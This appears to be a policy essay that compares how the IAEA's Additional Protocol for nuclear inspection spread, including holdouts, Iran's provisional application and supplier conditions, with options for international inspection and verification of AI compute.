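With this kind of help, accession can be quick. Somalia signed its protocol on 25 March 2026, and the IAEA's treaty record shows it in force on 10 April, together with the underlying safeguards agreement. But outreach helps countries that lack information or staff, and Argentina and Brazil lack neither. An AI inspectorate that measured its success by the number of new members would be tempted to focus on the countries easiest to persuade, most of which have no large data centres.

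### The holdouts

At the end of 2025 the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a research project of Norwegian People's Aid, counted 50 states that had neither nuclear weapons nor a protocol in force. Forty of them had no nuclear facilities, and Guinea and Somalia have since left that group. The other ten are more important because they did have nuclear facilities.

| State | Position on the protocol | Main nuclear activity |
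|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Signed in 2018 | Two research reactors |
| Argentina | No steps taken | Three power reactors and a small enrichment plant |
| Belarus | Signed in 2005 | Two power reactors |
| Brazil | No steps taken | Two power reactors, an enrichment plant and a nuclear submarine project |
| Egypt | No steps taken | Research reactors, with four power reactors under construction |
| Iran | Signed in 2003 | One power reactor and a stock of highly enriched uranium |
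| Malaysia | Signed in 2005 | One research reactor |
| Saudi Arabia | No steps taken | A small research reactor project and plans for nuclear power |
| Syria | No steps taken | One small research reactor |
| Venezuela | No steps taken | A disused research reactor |

These countries have little in common. Malaysia and Algeria have small programmes and have already signed. Algeria may soon have more to inspect, since the IAEA is helping it prepare for possible nuclear power, according to NEI Magazine. Brazil and Egypt object to new duties while the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons, and Brazil and Argentina already inspect each other through a joint agency. Saudi Arabia accepted somewhat more inspection without the protocol in 2024, when it gave up an exemption for states with very little nuclear material. Its proposed nuclear deal with the United States would give inspectors access at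 two hours' notice, but only to declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

Iran is the most serious case. It began applying the protocol again in January 2016, without ratifying it, and stopped in February 2021. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the recent conflict, according to Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Reuters, 2026). As of June 2026, Iran had not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium had survived American and Israeli attacks, or where it was. An interim accord that month was supposed to bring inspectors back. In September the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had done no verification on the ground for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June,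 according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, all nuclear-armed, also have no protocol in force. The Ban Monitor's count leaves them out because it covers only states without nuclear weapons.

### Counting states and counting activity

One can measure how widely governments have accepted an inspection norm by the share of states that accept it, or by the share of the relevant activity that takes place in those states. Diplomats like to quote the first, which is easy to calculate, but the second comes closer to showing how much inspectors can see.

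By the end of 2025, 138 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73%) had accepted the Additional Protocol, including 54 of the 64 with nuclear facilities (84%). By a rough count, the states that had not accepted it operate only about eight of the 150 or so power reactors in states without nuclear weapons, so about 95% of those reactors are under the protocol.

Coverage is much lower for enrichment, the activity that matters most for building a bomb. Only about six states without nuclear weapons have had working enrichment plants in recent years: Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil, Argentina and Iran. Half of them are holdouts. The same norm therefore covers anywhere from half to nearly all of the activity, depending on what one counts. This range excludes the nuclear-armed states, where inspectors see only part of the activity.

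The two measures could diverge much further for AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 200 states and 20 million advanced AI chips. If 190 states, or 95%, join an agreement but hold only 4 million of the chips, or 20%, the ten states that refuse hold the other 16 million.

Suppose also that governments worry about training runs that need 100,000 chips. The ten holdouts have enough for 160 such runs at the same time, all of them out of the inspectors' sight. Now the inspectorate has a choice about where to put its diplomatic effort:

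- It could persuade the five smallest holdouts, with 20,000 chips each. Acceptance would rise from 95% to 97.5% of states, and coverage from 20% to 20.5% of chips.
- It could persuade one large holdout with 8 million chips. Acceptance would rise only to 95.5% of states, but coverage would jump to 60%.

A sensible inspectorate would choose the large holdout, even if the negotiation took years and everyone else had to wait for the announcement.

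### Where the compute is

The real distribution seems to be more lopsided than the example. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing clusters. The United States hosted roughly 75% of their total performance and China about 15%, leaving around 10% for the rest of the world. These shares are rough because the data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, Chinese companies may disclose less than American ones, and much has been built since.

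Still, only very large errors of that kind would change the basic point. If every member of the United Nations except the United States and China accepted AI inspection, the norm would have 191 members, or 99% of states, but would cover only about 10% of the compute. If only those two countries accepted, it would cover about 90%.

The figures show where the machines are, but whoever controls them may be in another country. For example, an American company may own a data centre in the Gulf and rent it to a customer in Europe. The host state can let inspectors in, but it may not be able to make the owner hand over logs kept elsewhere.

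The IAEA's count of about 146 states is also misleading because it leaves out Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC. The agency has only non-governmental relations with Taiwan's authorities, but it applies safeguards there, including the measures of the Additional Protocol. This is a useful precedent, because any system that tracks chips from the factory would have to begin in Taiwan.

### Can AI wait this long?

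AI is probably changing too fast for an inspection norm to spread as slowly as the protocol did. The large group of EU members began applying the protocol in 2004, thirteen years after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme. The rules negotiated in 1997 still made sense by then because centrifuges had not changed drastically.

If the compute used to train the most capable AI models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 2,000-fold in the five and a half years that EU members took to apply the protocol after signing it. The doubling may well not continue, since chips and electricity are limited, but even a much slower rate would leave an inspection plan written at signing badly out of date.

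Meanwhile, Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than eighteen months later, 0.04 cents. These are the costs of running a model, so inspectors cannot infer directly from them how much compute a company needs to train one. But some of the savings come from smaller and more efficient models, which often need less training compute too.

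That makes it difficult to choose a threshold for inspection. Suppose the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. Matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the EU's current threshold, would then take only about 2.4 × 10²² operations five and a half years later. To catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to keep falling, and inspectors will end up visiting universities and small firms. Watching only the most capable models requires raising it instead, and former frontier models will drop out of the system. Since no fixed threshold would serve either aim for long, a treaty would need a procedure for changing it without another round of ratification.

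The nuclear record is slightly more encouraging when measured by the amount of nuclear activity covered than by the number of countries. By the end of 2004, only about a third of the world's countries had the protocol in force, but they included Japan, South Korea, Canada, Germany, Spain and Sweden, which together had most of the power reactors outside the nuclear-armed states. Many of the countries that joined later had little nuclear activity. If AI inspection needs only a few governments to cover most of the compute, the two decades the IAEA has spent on the remaining countries are a poor estimate of how long that would take.

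States can also move faster by applying the protocol provisionally before they ratify it. Iran notified the IAEA on 7 January 2016 that it would do this, and began nine days later. Governments worried about the pace of AI could likewise begin inspections while their parliaments debated the treaty. But as Iran's record also shows, a government that has not ratified can stop more easily. In a system where two countries hold most of the compute, a single withdrawal could suddenly end most of the inspection.

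## Should AI inspection begin as a voluntary commitment or a legal duty?

AI inspection can reasonably start as a voluntary practice. It already has on a small scale, and inspectors need somewhere to learn the job. The nuclear record suggests that it should not stay voluntary for long, because governments that admitted inspectors voluntarily tended to refuse when the inspectors had a serious question, or to stop when relations worsened. A legal duty does not guarantee access either. Iran has had a binding safeguards agreement since 1974, and inspectors have not seen its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025.

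### What people mean by "voluntary"

The word covers at least three arrangements, and arguments about inspection often slide from one to another.

| Arrangement | What the state has promised | If the state refuses or stops | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal visit | Only the visit it has agreed to | Inspectors can ask again | South Korea's laser research centre, 2002–2003 |
| Applying the protocol before ratifying it | To follow the protocol for the time being | Other governments can protest, but the state can end the arrangement by letter | Iran, 2003–2006 and 2016–2021 |
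| A protocol in force | To follow the protocol as a matter of law | The IAEA can report the state to its Board for non-compliance | South Korea since 2004 |

During informal visits, which the IAEA calls "transparency visits", inspectors ask to see things that no agreement entitles them to see, and a state that refuses breaks no rule. A state that applies the Additional Protocol before ratifying it goes further, since it submits the declarations and admits inspectors on the protocol's terms. If it does this under the protocol's clause on provisional application, general treaty law normally binds it while the arrangement lasts, but it can end the arrangement by giving notice that it doesn't intend to join.

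Diplomats who call the Additional Protocol voluntary nearly always mean that a state is free not to conclude one. Once a protocol is in force, it binds the state. People who call an AI company's outside testing voluntary usually mean that the company could stop at any time.

### The laser laboratory

Hibbs cites North Korea, Iran and South Korea to argue that informal visits are ineffective because states have no duty to grant inspectors' requests. Iran supports this argument better than North Korea does. In the 1990s, inspectors found no violations on visits that Iran had arranged in advance to a few suspicious sites, but in 2003 the IAEA cited Iran for eighteen years of undeclared nuclear work. North Korea's best-known refusal was of a special inspection, which the IAEA could already demand under a binding agreement, so the case counts against legal duties about as much as against informal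 visits.

South Korea is the most useful case because inspectors asked to see the same laboratory before and after the protocol took effect. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the agency asked to visit a laser research centre in Daejeon as a transparency measure on 10 December 2002 and again on 1 April 2003. South Korea refused both times. Its protocol took effect on 19 February 2004, and it let the inspectors in that March. But it wouldn't allow environmental samples until it had submitted its first declaration, and officials still maintained that the laser work had involved no nuclear material.

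In its declaration on 23 August, South Korea gave a different account. Scientists had used the lasers to enrich uranium in three experiments in early 2000. They made only about 200 milligrams, at an average enrichment of 10%, though some of it reached 77%. Inspectors were on site within a week, and the Director General told the Board on 13 September, less than seven months after the protocol took effect. South Korea then disclosed that it had also made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s. Some of this conversion work became known only because inspectors investigated.

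The plutonium evidence, by contrast, came from inspections under the older agreement. Inspectors had wiped surfaces at a declared reactor site, and in November 1997 the IAEA found two particles containing plutonium. When the agency asked South Korea about them in December 1999, South Korea acknowledged nothing. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, the agency asked again that December, and in March 2004 South Korea admitted that it had carried out an experiment in 1982. The protocol may have sped up the admission, but the IAEA had found the evidence and asked about it before the protocol took effect.

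That November, the Board expressed serious concern, noted that the quantities were small, and said the case demonstrated the protocol's utility (IAEA, 2004). The last point seems right about the enrichment but a bit generous about the plutonium.

The government also said it had discovered the enrichment experiments only in June 2004, and the scientists had acted without its knowledge. If that is true, the duty to file a complete declaration probably led officials to question their own laboratories, after two requests for a visit had failed to do so. Many governments may know even less about what happens inside AI companies. A legal duty to declare large training runs would give them a reason to find out.

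### Iran applies the protocol twice

Iran signed its Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006), Iran treated the protocol "as if it were in force" until 6 February 2006, submitting its declarations on time and giving inspectors access. On 4 February the IAEA Board called on Iran to ratify the protocol promptly, and the Director General reported the Board's demands to the Security Council. Two days later Iran sent a letter suspending all its non-binding measures immediately.

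Hibbs considers the inspections of this period informal and less effective than they would have been with the protocol in force. The IAEA's report supports him only in part. Inspectors used the protocol's complementary access at three locations in the last few months alone. They also made transparency visits, some of which went beyond what the protocol offers. In November 2005 they took samples at the Parchin military site and found no nuclear material. The Board wanted more such access, including interviews and records of equipment purchases, but acknowledged that neither the safeguards agreement nor the protocol required Iran to provide it. In January 2006 Iran refused to let inspectors interview the former head of a research centre. It made him available on 26 February, nearly three weeks after it had suspended the protocol.

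So informal access can be a useful supplement to legal access. It is a poor substitute, because the state chooses what to show.

Iran's second period began on 16 January 2016, as part of the nuclear deal it had reached with the United States and other powers the year before. This time it formally invoked the protocol's clause on provisional application. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that inspectors used it in February 2019 to take samples at a site Iran had never declared, where they found particles of processed uranium. In January 2020 they asked to take samples at two more sites, and Iran refused. The Board called for prompt access in June, the Director General went to Tehran in August, and inspectors had visited both sites by the end of September. They found uranium particles there too, which Iran had not explained by the following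 February.

Iran stopped applying the protocol again on 23 February 2021, after about a week's notice. Crisis Group reports that Iran's envoy offered to resume all the voluntary measures if the United States effectively lifted its sanctions. Iran was now using inspection to bargain. Over the two periods, it applied the protocol for a little over seven of the 23 years since signing it.

In the same letter, Iran also ended its undertaking to give the IAEA early design information about new nuclear plants. The Director General replied the next day that this undertaking was part of Iran's binding safeguards arrangements and that Iran could not suspend it on its own. His report that month contains no such objection to Iran's decision to stop following the protocol, presumably because he had no legal ground for one.

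### When a binding duty fails

The legal argument did not get inspectors into Iran's plants. After American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi told the agency's Board that September that a national law could not create obligations for the IAEA and that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force (IAEA, 2025). More than a year later, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

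*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026) describes a confidential IAEA report that gives Iran's reasons. Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also worried about leaks, since the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The places inspectors have never seen include an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran first told the IAEA about the plant shortly before the strikes, which began on the day inspectors were due to visit. Early design information is meant to prevent such late disclosures.

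The duty still has some effect. Iran does not deny that it owes the inspections and says it will resume them once conditions permit, so the open dispute is about when and on what terms. The Board can also treat a refusal as a breach, which it could not do when Iran declined to ratify the protocol.

Better treaty wording won't reassure a government that thinks inspection reports will help an enemy choose targets. A register of AI data centres could raise the same fear, because it would show rival powers where the centres are.

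### Trying to make the protocol compulsory

The obvious way to deal with states that refuse the protocol is to require it of every NPT member without nuclear weapons. Supporters have tried to do this at the NPT's review conferences, which normally meet every five years and adopt their conclusions by consensus. Hibbs writes that the Netherlands and Sweden proposed the requirement in 2000 and that other states told them it was premature.

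In 2010 the conference encouraged all members to conclude a protocol as soon as possible. It also recorded, in words that VERTIC quotes, that "it is the sovereign decision of any state" whether to do so. It described the older agreement and the protocol together as "the enhanced verification standard". This wording was probably a compromise, because members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had opposed calling the protocol simply the standard.

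In the early 2020s, the movement still held that voluntary undertakings "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations", according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2023). Its members behave less uniformly than this suggests. By 2012, 75 of them had concluded Additional Protocols, and Chile, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had openly departed from the movement's position at the 2010 conference. South Africa wants every state to join, but voluntarily. Many of these governments apparently accept inspection but object to other countries making it obligatory.

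Disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine kept the 2015 and 2022 conferences, respectively, from reaching agreement. According to *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial and unverified comparison of two drafts from May 2026, both drafts describe the protocol as a "voluntary, sovereign decision" that becomes a legal obligation once in force. Both also encourage states to join and to apply the protocol provisionally until it enters into force. If the comparison is accurate, the wording 26 years after the Dutch and Swedish proposal put, if anything, slightly more emphasis on choice than before.

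The conference did not adopt even that. Its president, Do Hung Viet, announced on 22 May that there was no consensus. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that he attributed this to "a very important reason", a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran, while Iran rejected the reference and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its facilities. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the president had already cut much longer passages on Iran down to this one paragraph. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks that several other disputes could also have blocked the draft. None of these accounts lists the protocol as one of the disputes, probably because the draft's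 wording on it required so little of anyone.

The consensus rule largely explains this. Brazil, Egypt and Iran all belong to the NPT, so each could veto the requirement that would have bound it. An AI agreement that starts as a voluntary commitment and needs every member's consent to become compulsory would give its most reluctant members the same veto.

### Is the protocol really optional?

John Carlson, formerly Australia's director general for safeguards, argued in VERTIC's 2011 paper that the conferences were debating a choice that states had already made. NPT members without nuclear weapons promised to accept "the Agency's safeguards system", and that system changes over time. The standard safeguards agreement did not exist when the treaty took effect in 1970, yet nobody thinks members are free to ignore it. Members also promised to place all their nuclear material under safeguards,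 and the IAEA must check that they have. On this view, the protocol only spells out how to carry out these existing duties.

Carlson also argued that the protocol had become the normal form of safeguards, since 55 of the 62 NPT members with significant nuclear activities but no recognised nuclear weapons had signed it. In Carlson's view, states could not pick which parts of the safeguards system to accept.

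This is hard to accept as a legal argument. Carlson himself reports that the two Directors General who oversaw the negotiations, Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, agreed that joining was voluntary. Governments had deliberately put the new powers into a separate agreement that each state would conclude for itself. The fact that a high proportion of states signed doesn't show that they thought they had to, and only 47 of the 62 had brought the protocol into force.

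Carlson's argument is more persuasive as a claim about what other countries may expect. Once most states with nuclear plants have accepted stronger inspection, a state that refuses it needs to explain why. Carlson also suggested that if a state refuses the protocol, the IAEA could demand much of the same information through special inspections. He admitted that this was less than ideal, and North Korea's refusal to allow a special inspection suggests why.

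AI inspectors could not use Carlson's argument, because no government has promised to accept an AI inspection system, whether fixed or evolving. A first treaty could easily fix that by having members accept the inspection rules "as amended" and allowing a large majority of members to amend them. Later measures would then bind everyone who had joined.

### Would states comply if others forced them?

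When exporting countries considered making the protocol a condition of all nuclear trade, officials from states that disliked the idea argued that governments compelled to join would resent it and not carry it out. They warned that inspectors would get poor declarations and grudging cooperation during visits, and that the protocol would lose credibility even in the countries that took it seriously.

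Hibbs rejects this, arguing that the protocol has the same legal foundation as the older safeguards agreements, so the IAEA can report a state that violates it to the Board in the same way. States seemed to expect strict enforcement. Canada and Sweden, for example, disclosed old nuclear activities they had not reported before and worked with the agency to account for them.

This answers the worry about credibility better than the worry about information. Canada and Sweden were willing members, so their candour is weak evidence of how candid a state would be if it joined under duress. Iran is a closer case. It accepted the protocol in 2003 under suspicion and in 2016 as part of a bargain over sanctions, and left both times when the pressure or the bargain changed. But Iran was never permanently bound, so we can't tell from its record how much resentment mattered and how much the easy exit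 did.

Hibbs probably has the stronger argument. When a reluctant state blocks a visit it has a duty to allow, inspectors learn less than they wanted, but other governments learn that it blocked the visit. A state with no such duty reveals much less about itself by turning inspectors away. Grudging compliance might be a bigger problem for AI, since much of the proposed evidence would come from logs that the operator keeps. An inspectorate that expected resentment would want to rely more on chip counts and power meters.

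### Voluntary AI inspection in 2026

In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

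This is the nearest AI equivalent of a transparency visit, and it went better than most of the nuclear ones. Anthropic let outsiders in, and they contradicted its account. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers, so readers have to rely on METR's description of that evidence.

Some redaction is unavoidable, and the IAEA also keeps much of what it learns confidential. But IAEA inspectors report to the agency's Board, where governments can declare a state in breach. AI has no comparable international body that could have received the full evidence from METR. One company's cooperation also doesn't oblige other companies to cooperate, or Anthropic to do so again, and the companies most willing to invite evaluators may well have the least to hide.

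Governments have so far promised little more. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory can decide that outside testing is inappropriate and refuse it without breaking its promise, much as South Korea could refuse inspectors access to its laser centre in 2002 without breaching a legal duty.

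The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so it includes some of the main users of American compute even though the US government stayed out. No nuclear precedent quite matches this. Companies could get testing started in a country whose government refuses to join, but they could not keep it going if that government told them to stop.

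Two weeks later, Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. A year is short compared with the five and a half that the protocol took, but the committee that wrote the standard safeguards agreement in 1970–71 needed only nine months. Its members did not have to argue over whether inspection should be compulsory, because the NPT had already settled that. A year might be enough for governments to agree on a short general duty and appoint a body to work out the details. It is very unlikely to be enough for them to agree on a detailed inspection system and ratify it.

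### From practice to treaty

Some researchers hope voluntary checking will grow into firmer arrangements. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove facts about how the chip has been used. A developer releasing a new model could then show how much compute training took, or which safety tests it ran and when, without handing over the model. If few of these devices were available, developers could use them only for tests on the finished model.

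They suggest that developers or governments could start doing this informally. Each would see that its rivals were following certain norms and feel less pressure to cut corners. The practice could then "evolve into a formal international agreement, if desired".

The first half of this claim is plausible, since the field trials of environmental sampling and South Africa's openness both helped shape the protocol. But voluntary practice never produced a duty to join, and the phrase "if desired" skips over that step.

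Aarne and Petrie describe other limits. Verification cannot physically stop a violation or force anyone to take part. Compliance and participation both depend on the threat of a penalty, such as an end to chip sales, and the actors most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to care about such a penalty. If only some data centres have the devices, a secret race could continue in the others. They expect the early devices to be improvised and doubt that rival states would trust these for long. An international body would have to agree on a design and supervise its manufacture.

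The nuclear cases suggest several conditions that would help a voluntary commitment become a legal duty, and these should be written down before inspections begin. One is that the evidence should go to a body with the authority to act on it, even if the public sees only a summary. METR's review could have ended differently if such a body had existed.

An AI agreement should also require states to give notice before they leave. Iran gave no notice when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, and about a week's notice when it stopped again in 2021. In the earlier worked example, the declared training run lasted 60 days, so a state that could leave with a week's notice might finish a run of that size before other governments had agreed on a response. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. An AI agreement would need at least that much, and inspectors would need to keep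 their access until the notice period ends.

Hardware might eventually make leaving even slower. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would block certain computations unless most or all of the parties had approved a change to the rules. A government that left would still own chips that enforced the old rules, and would have to manufacture new ones to escape them. This would directly address the weakness in Iran's provisional application. But states would have to accept chips they do not fully control, which seems a much bigger request than admitting inspectors. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that such commitments could be very difficult to implement reliably.

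To move from voluntary to mandatory inspection, governments could agree at the start that the rules will bind all signatories once states hosting a set share of the world's AI compute have ratified. If the United States has roughly 75% of compute and China 15%, a threshold of 80% would require ratification by the United States but not China. A threshold of 90% would require both, so either could block the treaty indefinitely. Something similar happened to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first.

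Signatories could apply the rules provisionally until they ratify, as Iran did, but with a deadline. A state that had not ratified after, say, two years would lose any benefits of membership. Signatories of the Additional Protocol never faced such a deadline, and some have still not ratified it after two decades. A deadline would work only if those benefits were worth keeping, and the most obvious one to offer is access to AI technology.

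## Did making nuclear supply conditional on the protocol work?

Nuclear exporters have long sold technology on condition of inspection, and a few have also required buyers to accept the Additional Protocol. This requirement seems to have worked with buyers who had little objection to the protocol, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and it mostly failed with buyers who objected to it. Russia is building four power reactors in Egypt, which has never accepted the protocol. In July 2026 the United States, after years of insisting on the protocol, signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require it.

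### How a supplier can require inspection

Governments license nuclear exports, so they can stop their companies from selling to a country that refuses certain inspections. A government can announce this condition as national policy, write it into a treaty with the buyer, or agree on it with other exporting countries. The supplier has the most influence before the first delivery. Once a reactor is running, the supplier can still withhold fuel and spare parts, but the buyer already has most of what it wanted.

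American law requires a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before significant civilian nuclear trade with another country. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy group, lists nine conditions the law sets for these agreements. For example, a partner without nuclear weapons must have IAEA safeguards on its whole nuclear programme, and the United States can demand its exports back if the partner tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement.

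The Additional Protocol is not one of the nine nonproliferation requirements that US law sets for a 123 agreement. Congress came close to adding it in a law for the 2020 fiscal year, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). The law bars the administration from sending Congress the proliferation assessment required for review of a 123 agreement with certain governments that have no protocol, but the administration can waive this restriction by submitting a report. Requiring the protocol was therefore a strong American habit, but a president could make an exception by explaining the decision.

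The United States has nuclear cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements, with 51 countries that have the protocol in force and only two that do not, according to *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The two are presumably Argentina and Brazil, which concluded their agreements shortly after the protocol was ready. These figures are little evidence that making supply conditional caused countries to adopt the protocol, because many of the 51 are EU members, which share a single agreement and adopted the protocol together for reasons of their own.

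### Australia's condition for all trade

According to Hibbs, Australia was the only country in 2012 that explicitly required the protocol for any trade in nuclear equipment and materials. The United States and some other countries in effect required it only when they concluded new trade agreements.

Australia's main nuclear export is uranium, and a buyer who dislikes the condition can buy from Kazakhstan, Canada or Namibia instead. Many of Australia's customers, such as Japan, had accepted the protocol anyway. It is hard to identify a country that joined in order to buy Australian uranium, so the policy probably did more to keep Australia's own trade consistent than to persuade other countries to join. Australia also gave up few sales by keeping the policy, because few likely customers had not accepted the protocol.

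### The suppliers' rule of 2011

A condition is harder to avoid if all the sellers impose it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree common rules for nuclear trade, tried this in June 2011 for the two most sensitive technologies, enrichment and the reprocessing of used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Under the new guideline, members should export these only to a country that has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

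The guideline makes an exception for buyers that have not yet brought the protocol into force. They can qualify by "implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional system that the IAEA's Board has approved. Hibbs reports that the group added the exception after a few countries objected, particularly Brazil, which has a joint inspection agency with Argentina. Both countries belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so Brazil could have blocked the rule altogether.

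The Nuclear Suppliers Group had earlier planned to consider requiring the protocol for all nuclear trade, but some governments objected and it never did so. Countries without the protocol in force could therefore still buy reactors and fuel, which make up most of the market. Russia is building four reactors in one such country, Egypt, and has built two in another, Belarus.

Suppliers probably found the narrower rule easier to accept because it blocked few sales they would otherwise have made. Few countries want to buy an enrichment plant, and suppliers already discouraged such sales. Some suppliers also have a commercial reason to refuse. The Arms Control Association points out that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, likes to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. A customer that enriches its own uranium may not need that fuel.

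The rule's record is difficult to judge because the United States had never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country without nuclear weapons, so the rule confirmed existing American practice. The rule is also non-binding, and a member that ignores it faces little more than complaints from other members.

### India's exemption

Three years earlier, the suppliers had already shown with India that they would relax a rule for a customer they cared about. They had set up the group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Since 1992, its guidelines had barred most nuclear sales to countries without IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. India could not meet that condition without giving up its weapons programme, and it had never joined the NPT.

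In September 2008, after a long American campaign, the group exempted India. In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under safeguards and conclude an Additional Protocol. So the exemption produced a protocol, which took effect in 2014, and within weeks Australia agreed to sell India uranium. But critics call India's protocol a weak version of the model text, which India, as a state outside the NPT, had no duty to adopt in full. The suppliers dropped their demand that all of India's nuclear activities be inspected, and accepted limited inspection of the plants India chose to call civilian.

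The Bush administration may also have overestimated the commercial return from its nuclear deal with India. It had argued that the deal would lead to sales of American reactors, but according to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since the deal was completed in 2008. Washington also wanted closer relations with India as a counterweight to China. Other buyers could see that suppliers might relax a rule for a country with enough strategic importance.

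### Two agreements in the Gulf

The UAE's 2009 agreement with the United States became known as the "gold standard". In *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised*, a column for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, former Australian safeguards official John Carlson writes that the UAE agreed to have no enrichment plants and to accept the Additional Protocol. The United States may end the cooperation if the UAE acquires an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

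In return, the UAE got a promise of equal treatment, which made it safer to go first. A written minute to the agreement provides that its terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of American agreements with other Middle Eastern countries. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for consultations on amending its own.

Saudi Arabia refused similar terms for years. The United States had sought an agreement since 2012, but in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported little progress because the two sides still disagreed over the protocol, enrichment and reprocessing. As a senator, Marco Rubio co-wrote a bill that would have required the protocol and a ban on both technologies, but by 2026 he was Secretary of State in the administration that dropped these demands.

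US Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the new 30-year agreement on 20 July 2026, and Saudi energy minister Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman signed it two days later. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a "multi-billion-dollar partnership" with great access for American companies, as well as "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation".

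The U.S.-Saudi agreement leaves open whether Saudi Arabia will enrich uranium. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes a two-year joint study of whether enrichment there makes commercial sense. If it does, the United States might build and run a plant in the country. If it doesn't, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium by itself or with another partner after ten years, according to The Wall Street Journal. Two side letters to the agreement are still classified.

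### What inspectors could see in Saudi Arabia

Instead of the protocol, the two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. The IAEA's Board must approve the agreement, and it must be in place, before any joint nuclear work begins. Its extra measures apply at "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate. The table, based mainly on the Arms Control Association's reading of the documents sent to Congress, compares the agreement with the protocol.

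| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice for a visit | Normally 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| Where short-notice access applies | Any nuclear site in the country | Covered sites only |
| Uranium mines and mills | The state declares them, and inspectors may visit | Apparently exempt if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Environmental samples | Possible at declared places and anywhere else the IAEA names | Possible at covered sites |
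| A question that inspectors cannot resolve on the site | They can ask for access elsewhere | The two governments consult the IAEA "without delay" |
| Undeclared places | Inspectors can ask to go there and take samples | No apparent right of access |

Saudi Arabia must also describe each building where joint work takes place, report its nuclear imports from the United States, and submit a ten-year plan for its nuclear fuel activities. The IAEA decides how often to visit, but it must keep visits "to the minimum consistent with the objective of the agreement".

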